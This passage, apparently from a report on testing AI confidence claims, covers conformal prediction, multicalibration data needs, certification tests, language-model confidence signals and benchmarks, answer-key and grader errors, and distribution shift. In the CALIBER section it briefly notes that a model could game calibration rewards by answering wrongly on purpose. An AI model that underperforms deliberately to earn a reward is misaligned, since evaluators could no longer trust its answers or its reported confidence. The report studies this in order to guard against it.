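With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If q is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a fall of 12, the doctor tells the patient to expect a fall of 6 to 18. For a classifier, the "error" can be one minus the probability the model gave the true class. The answer is then the set of all classes the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

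The guarantee is that

P(the range contains the true outcome) ≥ 1 − α

provided that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. The new patient's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. Nothing in this argument depends on the quality of the model. A poor model makes large errors, and its ranges are wide. If the calibration sample is too small, the position in step 4 is greater than n and the range has to be infinite, so 95% coverage takes at least 19 cases.

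The 90% is an average over calibration samples as well as over patients. Once the developer has drawn a sample, q is fixed, and the true coverage may be above or below 90%. If no two errors are equal, true coverage varies like the 90th smallest of 99 random numbers between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.03. About one calibration sample in sixteen gives a true coverage below 85%. With 999 cases instead of 99, the standard deviation drops to just under 0.01.

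An assessor approves one system, built with one sample, so she should ask for a safety margin. With 999 cases, the standard method uses the 900th smallest error, and the true coverage reaches 90% in only about half of all samples. Using the 916th smallest error instead raises that share to about 96%.

Coverage is also a weaker property than calibration, because it concerns one chosen rate and gives no probability for any particular answer. Gupta and colleagues consider an outcome that has an even chance in every case. A system that always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, and a doctor can weigh that figure against the cost of treatment. A system that gives sets with 90% coverage has to include both outcomes in at least 80% of cases. For the retinal scans, a set containing both "diseased" and "healthy" looks the same for a patient with a 15% chance of disease as for one with a 50% chance.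 Sets are more useful when there are many possible answers or when the answer is a number. A rule meant to let people act on stated probabilities should not accept coverage in place of calibration.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is a separate component that estimates a model's error rate from conditions such as darkness, rain or a dirty lens. It doesn't have to use the model's own confidence. *DIN SPEC 92005*, an article by the German software research institute Fraunhofer IESE about the specification of that name, lists the institute's papers on wrappers since 2019.

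A typical wrapper uses a decision tree to sort situations into groups with different error rates. Engineers list features that might affect the model, and an algorithm builds the tree from labelled cases. They then use a fresh labelled sample to calculate an upper limit on the error rate in each group. Suppose a model misreads 30 out of 1,000 labelled images of road signs taken at night in the rain. The upper limit at 95% statistical confidence is about 4%, and the wrapper attaches that figure to every later image taken in such conditions.

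This is close to histogram binning, but the bins depend on the situation instead of the model's score. An inspector can read the conditions and ask whether the engineers left one out. But two images in the same group get the same figure even if one is sharp and the other barely legible. The limits are also deliberately cautious, so the gap between 3% and 4% would count as calibration error in a test that penalises underconfidence. And if a tree has twenty groups, each with its own 95% limit, about one limit may be too low by chance unless the developer sets each more strictly.

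### What no method can guarantee for a single case

Suppose a system's ranges contain the true outcome for 95% of patients in one group, which makes up four fifths of the population, and for only 70% of the rest. The overall coverage is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90

and the system meets a 90% requirement exactly. Barber and colleagues give a starker example, in which the doctor's statements are right 95% of the time overall but never for patients under 25. Average calibration has the same weakness, because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another at the same score.

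If a method guarantees 95% coverage for each patient, given everything the system knows about that patient, and does so for every possible population, its ranges must have infinite average length for almost every patient. Barber and colleagues restate this theorem, which comes from Vovk and from Lei and Wasserman. The only exceptions are patients whose recorded details exactly match those of a noticeable share of the population. For anyone else, the sample contains no identical patient, and without further assumptions, outcomes could change abruptly at exactly that combination of age, history and symptoms.

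A weaker demand might be 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A developer can meet this crudely by building ranges with 99.5% coverage overall, which miss 0.5% of all cases. Even if all the misses fall in a single subgroup of one tenth, they amount to 5% of it. But 99.5% ranges can be very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method does essentially better. This is because "every subgroup" includes arbitrary collections of unrelated patients, including one made up largely of the patients whom the system gets wrong.

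*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for relaxed versions of the guarantee and for estimates of a single patient's mean or median outcome. A patient's probability of disease is such a mean, so a distribution-free margin around it cannot shrink to zero as data accumulate. A developer can do better by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes, but then has to defend that assumption, as with the smoothness assumption in calibration tests. Barber and colleagues instead suggest limiting the guarantee to a restricted collection of groups, such as patients who resemble one another.

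Without assumptions about the population, evaluators can verify a requirement that a system's confidence be right for named groups, but not, in any useful form, a requirement that it be right "for each individual".

### Calibration within every named group

Multicalibration, introduced by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018, means calibration within every group in a specified collection. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital risk score used to decide who receives a follow-up visit. The score may be calibrated overall but too high for older patients and too low for patients of one clinic. Correcting each group separately fails when groups overlap, because an older patient from that clinic would have two corrected scores.

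A common measure of the error is

multicalibration error = the largest value, over all groups, of (group's share of the population × ECE within the group)

Because this measure weights each group's error by the group's size, a multicalibration error of only 0.02 allows an ECE of 0.4 in a group that makes up 5% of the population. To hold such a group to an ECE of 0.02, the limit on this measure would have to be 0.001. A regulator who cares about small groups would do better to set the tolerance within each group.

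Several papers from 2026 establish how much data multicalibration takes. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, training a predictor to a multicalibration error of at most ε takes about 1/ε³ labelled cases, whereas average calibration takes about 1/ε². Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many cases for multicalibration and four times as many for average calibration. At ε = 0.02, the expressions equal 125,000 and 2,500, but they omit constants and logarithmic factors.

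Average calibration takes few cases to achieve because a developer can give every case the same score, the overall average, as System A does. This doesn't work for the small collection of groups that the paper constructs, where any multicalibrated predictor must follow the true probability closely from one input to the next. Learning the true probability in that detail takes many more cases. The gap in rates disappears if the list of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, because the developer can then divide the population into cells according to which groups a case belongs to and estimate one average per cell. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 cells, so the rate is better but the constant may be large.

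The number of groups itself has little effect. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give the number of cases as roughly

(1/ε + ln(number of groups)) ÷ ε²

With ε = 0.02, going from ten groups to a thousand raises this by about 9%. Earlier methods with the same cubic rate produced predictors whose scores are partly random, so two identical patients could receive different scores. Noarov and Roth point out that this randomness also complicates auditing, and they show how to reach the same rate with a predictor that always gives the same input the same score.

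Other guarantees need fewer or more cases. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study predictors that are calibrated overall and whose errors average out to zero within each group, but that need not be calibrated at every score within a group. This takes about 1/ε^2.5 cases if random scores are allowed and the number of groups is moderate. A predictor that must report several linked quantities, such as a mean and a variance, needs more cases. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, find that k such quantities take about 1/ε^(k+2) cases, which is 1/ε⁴ for a mean and a variance.

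These figures are for training a predictor. Regulators usually need to check a finished one, a task Okoroafor analyses separately. If the system gives m different scores, about (d + m)/ε² cases are enough to estimate its multicalibration error to within ε. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the collection of groups is, and for ten groups it is at most 3. For a system with ten fixed confidence levels, the number of cases needed therefore grows only as 1/ε². If the number of levels increases in proportion to 1/ε, the number of cases again grows as 1/ε³.

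Computing time can be another obstacle to checking. Some collections of groups, such as all those a small decision tree could describe, are too large to list. Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no fast algorithm can estimate the error even approximately for some large collections, although a fast algorithm can train a multicalibrated predictor for them. An assessor with ten named groups can avoid this problem by calculating the error in each. Regulators therefore have a practical reason to name the groups in advance.

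### A proposed certification test

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a master's thesis at ETH Zurich that appeared online in 2024, proposes a test of this kind. Its main example is a camera system that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway and gives a range for it. The test checks calibration within subgroups meaningful to an engineer, such as times of day or runway locations, rather than on every possible image. Subgroups matter because a system that is too cautious by day and overconfident at dusk could appear calibrated on average.

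For each feature, the tester forms subgroups of at least 10,000 cases with similar values. In each subgroup, she checks that the stated ranges contain the true position at least as often as they should, less a margin of 10%. She also checks that the ranges are not too narrow overall. Both checks are one-sided because Valentin regards overconfidence as the danger and tolerates caution. She then counts the checks the system failed and compares the total with the number expected by chance.

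The figure of 10,000 comes from a simulation of a perfectly calibrated system. With a 10% margin, the system failed the coverage check in 31% of trials with 1,000 cases and in 2% with 10,000. (The thesis elsewhere puts the second figure at about 1%, but 100 trials are too few to distinguish 1% from 2%.) Valentin does not calculate how often the check accepts a badly calibrated system, which a regulator would need to know more than how often it rejects a well calibrated one.

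The thresholds are also lenient. The margin is relative, so ranges stated at 90% may contain the true position only 81% of the time, which nearly doubles the rate of misses. The final step appears to reject a system only if a perfectly calibrated one would fail that many checks less than 0.1% of the time. If each check has a 1% false-failure rate, a system that failed two checks out of ten would still be certified. As with the tests that Lee and colleagues discuss, a pass means only that the data did not prove miscalibration. The idea of testing named subgroups is still sound if the assessor treats each subgroup as miscalibrated until the data show otherwise.

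### Does every group need its own sample?

Wang argues that testing groups makes regulation infeasible. At an error rate of 0.05, a tolerance of 0.02 and L = 1, the preprint's formula requires 6,250 cases for one group. If the smallest group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample needs 6,250 ÷ 0.05 = 125,000 cases to include that many of its members. Wang multiplies this by ten groups to reach 1.25 million, and compares the total with about 707,000 labelled chest X-rays in three public collections.

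The last multiplication is a mistake. A random sample of 125,000 cases contains about 6,250 members of the smallest group and at least as many of every other group. Each label counts for every group the patient belongs to, so the assessor can use the same sample ten times. Wang's total would make sense only if she threw away the whole sample after testing one group and drew another for the next. Wang repeats the step in a second example, with eight groups, an error rate of 0.02 and a tolerance of 0.01, and arrives at 3.2 million. Without it the figure is 400,000. In both examples the corrected number is below 707,000, so the shortage that Wang reports disappears. (An assessor could use those X-rays only for a claim about the hospitals they came from.)

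She can reduce the number further if she knows each patient's group before anyone labels the case. Age, sex and clinic are usually on record. She can then select 6,250 cases from each group, for a total of 62,500 (a twentieth of Wang's figure) if the ten groups don't overlap and fewer if they do.

Suppose the assessor tests ten groups and approves a system only if every group passes, and each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a group that exceeds the tolerance. A system with any such group is approved at most 5% of the time, because that group has to pass too. The developer bears the added risk of testing more groups, since a well-calibrated system has ten chances to fail by bad luck. In the retinal test with 5,000 scans, a perfectly calibrated system passed about 97% of the time. With ten groups of 5,000 scans each, it would pass all the tests only about seven times in ten. Raising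 each group to about 6,500 scans would bring that back to 97%.

An assessor might instead want a margin of error for each group, with 95% confidence that all ten hold at once. Setting each margin at 99.5% confidence achieves this, but it takes about 2.5 times as many cases to keep the margins as narrow as they would be at 95%. For a hundred groups, the factor is only about 4. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for multicalibration in general, where the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

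The rarity of the smallest group is a much more serious problem than the number of groups. If a rule covers combinations of characteristics, such as women over 80 photographed with one model of camera, some groups may make up only 0.1% of the population. Finding 6,250 members of such a group by random sampling would take 6.25 million cases. Selecting them from records avoids labelling the other cases, but the records must contain enough members of the group. A region that screens 100,000 people a year would see about 100 of them and would need more than 60 years to collect the sample.

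## Stated confidence and correct answers in language models

Every test described so far needs a confidence score for each answer and a label that marks the answer right or wrong. An image classifier produces scores automatically, and specialists can label its results. A language model produces text, so the tester has to choose what to treat as its confidence and, for many tasks, decide what counts as a right answer.

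### Three confidence signals

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that this is the only confidence signal that exists in every model by construction. But long answers get low figures simply because they are long. Twenty tokens at 95% each multiply to 36%. Testers therefore often take the root that corresponds to the number of tokens, T:

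normalised probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

This brings the example back to 95%. Neither figure is the probability that the answer is right. If a model gives 60% to "Paris" and 38% to "It is Paris", the 60% mostly reflects a choice of phrasing.

A model can also state its confidence in its text, as a percentage or in words such as "fairly sure", if the prompt asks for it. It may also hedge, express doubt or refuse to answer. Users read this behaviour as a sign of how confident the model is, but a tester who wanted to include it in an expected calibration error (ECE) would first have to convert it to a number, for example by deciding whether "I think" means 60% or 90%.

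A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can disagree. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Their calibration errors were similar, with the stated percentages often slightly better, and the token probabilities tended to be higher. However, the models reasoned in writing before they answered. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however bad the reasoning was, so its probability measures only whether the model repeats its own conclusion.

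A test has to use the signal that people or software will act on. A doctor reading a chat window sees only the text, while a program that sends doubtful answers to a reviewer may read token probabilities. Michael and colleagues could not get usable token probabilities for DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3, so an outside assessor of these models can test only the text unless the developer cooperates.

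### How the prompt changes the result

The percentage a model states depends on how someone asks for it, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that benchmarks have no standard wording. They also cite their own experiment, in which models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as the model's own output than when it was presented as the user's. A tester who pastes an answer into a new conversation and asks how likely it is to be right may therefore get a different figure from the one users see.

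Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked for one number, on a scale where 25 stood for a pure guess among four options. On questions that no model could know the answer to, the models mostly replied with 25%, possibly because the scale gave that number for a guess. They guessed right more than 25% of the time on these questions.

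Misleading text in the prompt has a larger effect, because it can change the answer as well as the confidence. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) adds distracting statements, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer, and records how often the model's answer changes. Answers that stay the same are correct more often than answers that change, so the method multiplies the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1 based on how stable the answer is. This reduced ECE from 23% to 7% on average across seven classification benchmarks and six models. Because the factor can't exceed 1, the method can't correct an underconfident model. It also needs labelled cases to fit the factor.

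*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study of six models, concludes that prompting can bring out calibration that a model already has but cannot create it. The models had to guess which of several answers a teenager wrote. For five of the six, confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. For three of the models, a rule that sent low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have caught wrong answers on this task less often than picking answers at random.

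The instructions that ask a model for its confidence are part of the system that a calibration claim describes, so a developer who rewrites them needs a new test. Users' own prompts belong to the declared population of inputs. If some users paste in web pages full of confidently stated errors, the test cases should include such pages.

### LifeEval and the effect of difficulty

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They preregistered their analyses and list where they later departed from the plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their chosen answers and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam and underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

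To separate difficulty from subject matter, the researchers built a test called LifeEval. Each of its 808 questions gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess will be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the correct probability. If the guess is k and the permitted distance is r, then

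P(guess is close enough) = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the probability of surviving to age i and qᵢ is the probability of dying at that age. LifeEval therefore avoids most of the sampling noise that makes other calibration tests so large, because the tester compares a stated probability with a known one and not with a single outcome.

When a guess had to be within one year of the correct answer, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, and 9.6% of guesses were correct. When it had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence falls as questions get harder, but not as fast as accuracy does. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

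As with System A, the result depends on the mix of questions. On a test with about 32% one-year questions and 68% twenty-year questions, average confidence and average accuracy would both be about 66%. A tester who compared only the averages would find nothing wrong, although the ECE would still be around 0.16. A developer can also lower the ECE by choosing questions at the difficulty where the model shifts from underconfidence to overconfidence. An assessor should therefore ask for results by difficulty, or at least check that the test questions are as hard as those in the declared population.

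The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models. Their ECE on LifeEval averaged 0.037, against 0.150, although their guesses were hardly better. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged 80%, when the true figure was 53%. Multiples of 5% made up 91% of the confidence figures from the chat models, compared with 61% from the reasoning models. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that LifeEval is an unusual task, and that the life tables may have been in some models' training data.

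### Newer models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private multiple-choice questions in four equal groups: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, recall of single words from books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

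The paper calls the models with the lowest Brier scores the best calibrated, but the score also rewards accuracy. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and the volunteer 70.5%. Anyone who simply stated those overall rates for every answer would score 0.143 and 0.208. Gemini improved on its figure by 0.04 and the volunteer by 0.10, so the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative about which answers were right. (Part of the reason is that the volunteer's accuracy ranged from 92% on the spatial puzzles to 28% on the unknowable facts.)

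The benchmark's baseline has a similar problem, because a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than it. The baseline is 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence, and five of the 15 models did worse. But a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% has no calibration error and also does worse, scoring 0.24. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does prove miscalibration, because no calibrated system can score above 0.25.

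A calibration claim has to say how the test counts refusals and answers that can't be scored. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treated a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favor models that refuse the hardest questions. Most of these refusals concerned copyright and had little to do with doubt. Michael and colleagues had no rule for 54 hedged answers, such as "maybe", and dropped them. They also kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced the law school set from 230 questions to 86. A product in use will also face questions like the 144 they removed.

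The main public source for a wider range of models is Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 2,500 difficult academic questions. It reports root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap across bins. Large gaps count for more in this measure than in ECE, so the two are not interchangeable.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error (points) |
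|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 |

The leaderboard's most accurate entry is right 54.8% of the time and has a calibration error of 39 points. The lowest calibration error of any entry is 20 points. Scale Labs reports an accuracy of 46.1% for Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest entries, but does not report its calibration error.

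These errors are far larger than a tolerance of 0.03, but the way the organisers chose the questions exaggerates them. They considered a short-answer question only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 10,000 candidate questions at 90% confidence and gets 1,000 wrong. If the organisers keep only those 1,000, the model's accuracy at 90% confidence is zero. The effect is weaker for later models that weren't used in the selection, but it doesn't disappear if they tend to fail on the same questions. The leaderboard shows that current models can be confidently wrong on very hard questions, but it doesn't measure how well calibrated they are on a declared population of questions that wasn't selected in this way.

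### How training affects calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 found that the second stage made the model's calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise the evidence as showing that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage, and that the later training worsens calibration even when it improves accuracy. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes overconfidence as the usual failure of models trained on human preferences. A developer therefore has to test the finished product, because good calibration before the second stage is weak evidence of good calibration in the model people use.

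Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also cite a 2025 argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks reward guessing, because they give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right would score 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so developers who train for high scores will train their models to guess. If benchmarks deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to penalise confident errors more heavily than abstentions.

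Developers can also reward calibration directly. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state one probability before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. The model attempts each problem several times during training. The first probability is rewarded for being close to the share of attempts that succeed, and the second for being close to 1 if that answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. Both rewards use squared differences, as the Brier score does. A separate reward for right answers prevents the model from earning the calibration rewards by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a low probability.

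The table gives results for 1,000 held-out mathematics problems with numerical answers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence is uninformative. CoCA-lite is a simplified version of an earlier method that states confidence only before reasoning. The smaller model has 7 billion parameters and the larger has 30 billion.

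| Training | ECE, smaller | AUROC, smaller | ECE, larger | AUROC, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one, compared with training for right answers only. With CoCA-lite, the larger model behaves much like System A, because its ECE is about as low as with CALIBER but its confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones.

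The improvement over ordinary training is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences in the figures are not very meaningful. With 3,000 answers spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.018 at this accuracy. Finlay and colleagues also saved each model at several points in training and picked the version with the best combination of ECE and AUROC on the same 1,000 problems used for the reported results. The figures are therefore somewhat optimistic, and an assessor would want a new sample of problems. The errors were mostly larger on other kinds of questions.

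Developers have methods for improving calibration, and most benchmarks already supply the labels needed to measure it. But none of the nine model reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed includes calibration results. The nine are the three named earlier and the reports for DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. The researchers call their review an illustration, not a complete survey, and it does not cover newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, whose reports may differ.

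### Errors in the answer key

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 99% confidence and 990 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If 4% of the answer key is wrong, the tester will mark about 40 of the right answers as errors, along with the 10 real ones. The measured accuracy will be about 95%, and the model will appear to make five times as many errors as it should. It would almost always fail the test described earlier, which allowed at most 12 errors in 1,000 answers.

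A larger sample doesn't help, because the key has the same error rate in the next 1,000 questions. The key distorts measured accuracy most where confidence is highest, and at 50% confidence it lowers measured accuracy by only about two points. The error can also favor the developer, since a model that states 95% and is right 99% of the time would look perfectly calibrated. A developer who recalibrated the first model against this key would make it underconfident.

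The assessor can fix most of this by asking specialists to recheck the 50 answers marked wrong, which would find the 40 faulty entries with a small fraction of the work of relabelling everything. This would miss cases where the model's answer and the key contain the same mistake. Such cases make up fewer than one answer in 1,000 if the mistakes are unrelated, but they could be much more common if both relied on the same outdated textbook. Rechecking only disagreements can also raise a model's measured accuracy but never lower it. A careful assessor would also have specialists recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

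A faulty answer key can greatly affect a model's measured accuracy and calibration, as *Humanity's Last Exam* shows. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 of its questions. They found 668 sound as written, corrected 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. On text questions where they had changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 points to 28. Across all the text questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell only from 45 points to 36, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 40 to 32.

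Faulty questions therefore account for some of the apparent overconfidence, but much of it remains after the corrections. The unsettled questions may explain some of the rest. The corrections may also favour the models. Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, used answers from several leading models to help identify suspicious questions and propose repairs, although human experts made the final decisions.

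### Grading by another model

Short answers to benchmark questions can be worded differently from the answer key, so testers often have another language model decide whether they match. Scale Labs uses OpenAI's o3-mini. Finlay and colleagues first run software checks for mathematics, then use a model from their own company, Cohere, for answers the checks can't settle.

A grader's mistakes can distort calibration without affecting overall accuracy much. If a is the true accuracy at some confidence level, s is the share of right answers the grader accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

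measured accuracy = s × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose s is 97% and f is 10%. Answers with a true accuracy of 70% then have a measured accuracy of 71%. But a true accuracy of 99% is measured as 96%, and a true accuracy of 30% is measured as 36%. A perfectly calibrated model therefore appears overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, which is easy to mistake for a flaw in the model.

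The assessor can estimate s and f from the specialists' verdicts on the sample described earlier, then solve the formula for a. This assumes that both rates are the same at every confidence level, but a grader might accept a wrong answer more readily when it is worded confidently. The specialists should therefore grade some answers from each level, especially the top one, where a stated confidence of 99% leaves the least room for grading errors.

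### Open-ended answers

Many tasks given to language models have no single correct answer. For example, many different summaries of a medical record would be acceptable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that neither confidence nor correctness has a settled definition for such tasks.

Calibration is hard to verify for long answers partly because they contain many claims. If a summary makes 20 claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 36%. A stated confidence of 95% would then be accurate for each claim but far too high for the whole summary. A developer could claim calibration for either one, so whoever writes the requirement has to specify which it covers. Testing calibration claim by claim also requires someone to divide each text into claims and check them all.

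To evaluate short free-form answers, Jin and colleagues ask the model the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and treat each group's share as the model's confidence in that answer. If seven out of ten answers name the same drug, the confidence in that drug is 70%. This method counts "Paris" and "It is Paris" as the same answer, and the model doesn't have to state a number. But it measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets 100%. Users also don't see this confidence unless the product samples several answers and displays the result.

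### Agent tasks

An AI agent that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and correcting its mistakes, may state a probability at the start, at the end or at each step. These probabilities refer to different events. Finlay and colleagues make the distinction precise for a single question. Before reasoning, the model can estimate only how often it would solve such a problem, but afterwards it can judge a particular solution.

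Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and solves it 60 times. A calibrated model would state 60% before every attempt. Afterwards, it might state 90% for 60 of its answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% for the other 40, of which 6 are right. Both sets of figures are calibrated, although they differ in every case. Someone needs the earlier figure to decide whether to give the model the job and the later one to decide whether to use its answer.

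*Blind Spots* (2026) describes a way to test the earlier figure. The researchers show a model only the instructions for a computing task, ask five times for its probability of success and average the answers. They compare this average with the model's success rate over repeated attempts, counting crashed attempts as failures. To calculate the margin of error, they resample whole tasks rather than single attempts, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes. Fifty tasks with 20 attempts each produce 1,000 results, but if the model nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others, those results provide little more information than 50 independent cases.

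*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports serious overconfidence in recent models answering questions as agents. The models routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence in that range for nearly all of its answers, while Claude Fable 5 varied its figures more.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a model on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's average stated probability of settling a conjecture was 62%, but it settled 9, or about 10%. The ECE was 0.51. Its confidence was still of some use for choosing problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved three of the eight problems it rated between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 it rated below 60%. The paper attributes many of the confident failures to arguments that reduced the conjecture to a plausible simpler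 statement but were not full proofs.

The researchers also had to decide what counted as success. The model solved 13 of the 100 problems on their original list. Removing problems that were not open at the cutoff date or were not valid targets, and applying stricter rules for a solution, left 9 solved out of 87. The choice hardly affected the ECE in this study because the model was so overconfident under every definition, but it would matter far more for a better calibrated agent. A programming agent that states 90% confidence might pass the automatic tests 90% of the time, satisfy the client 75% of the time, and satisfy the client without damaging anything else in the system 70% of the time. Its calibration error is 0, 0.15 or 0.20, depending on which of these counts as success. The developer has to define success before the test begins, along with the time limit, the number of attempts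 and the amount of human help the agent may have.

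## What happens when conditions change after the test

Every test and guarantee described so far assumes that the labelled cases and the later ones come from the same population. That assumption can fail soon after release. The clinics using the retinal system might start to see older patients, the health service might begin screening people without symptoms, or specialists might change their definition of the disease. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. How it affects calibration, and how likely people are to notice it without new labels, depends on what has changed.

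### Three kinds of shift

In an input shift (or covariate shift), the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same. For example, the patients may be older than those in the test, while a given scan still indicates the same chance of disease. A system whose confidence matches the true probability for each input stays calibrated on any mix. Other systems may not. System A, for example, became overconfident when the share of hard questions rose. The operator can detect an input shift without labels by comparing new inputs with those in the test. She can also correct for it by giving more weight to the labelled test cases that resemble the new ones, if the test included any.

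In a prevalence shift (or label shift), the share of positive cases changes, but positive and negative cases each look the same as before. Screening people without symptoms might have this effect. Nearly every score is then wrong, but anyone who knows the old and new prevalence can calculate by how much. If the new prevalence is unknown, the operator can estimate it without labels from how often the system predicts each outcome.

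In a concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes. If specialists adopt a stricter definition of a disease, a scan that used to count as diseased may now count as healthy. As long as the scans stay the same, the system's outputs do too, so unlabelled data do not show the change. The operator needs new labels or outside information, such as a notice that the definition has changed, to detect or correct it.

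### From half the cases to a tenth

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 scans, of which 500 show disease. The classifier gives a score of 80% to 200 of the diseased scans and 50 of the healthy ones. Since 200 of those 250 scans are diseased, the score is right. A health service then uses the classifier to screen 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. If nothing else has changed, 40% of the diseased and 10% of the healthy still get a score of 80%, or 40 diseased people and 90 healthy ones. The right score for this group is now 40 ÷ 130, or about 31%.

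The general rule uses odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

correct odds = stated odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

A score of 80% has odds of 4. The prevalence odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the correct odds are 4/9, which is a probability of 31%. By the same rule, 50% becomes 10% and 99% becomes 92%, but 99.9% drops only to 99.1%. A prevalence shift therefore has little effect on the calibration of a system that is justifiably near certain about most cases. The shift also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so AUROC, which depends only on that order, stays the same, and a hospital that monitored only AUROC would miss the change from 80% to 31%. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, which follows hospital models over time, measures both AUROC and calibration.

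To estimate the new prevalence without labels, the operator needs two rates from the original test. Suppose the classifier flagged 80% of diseased scans and 10% of healthy ones. If π is the new prevalence, then

share flagged = 0.8 × π + 0.1 × (1 − π)

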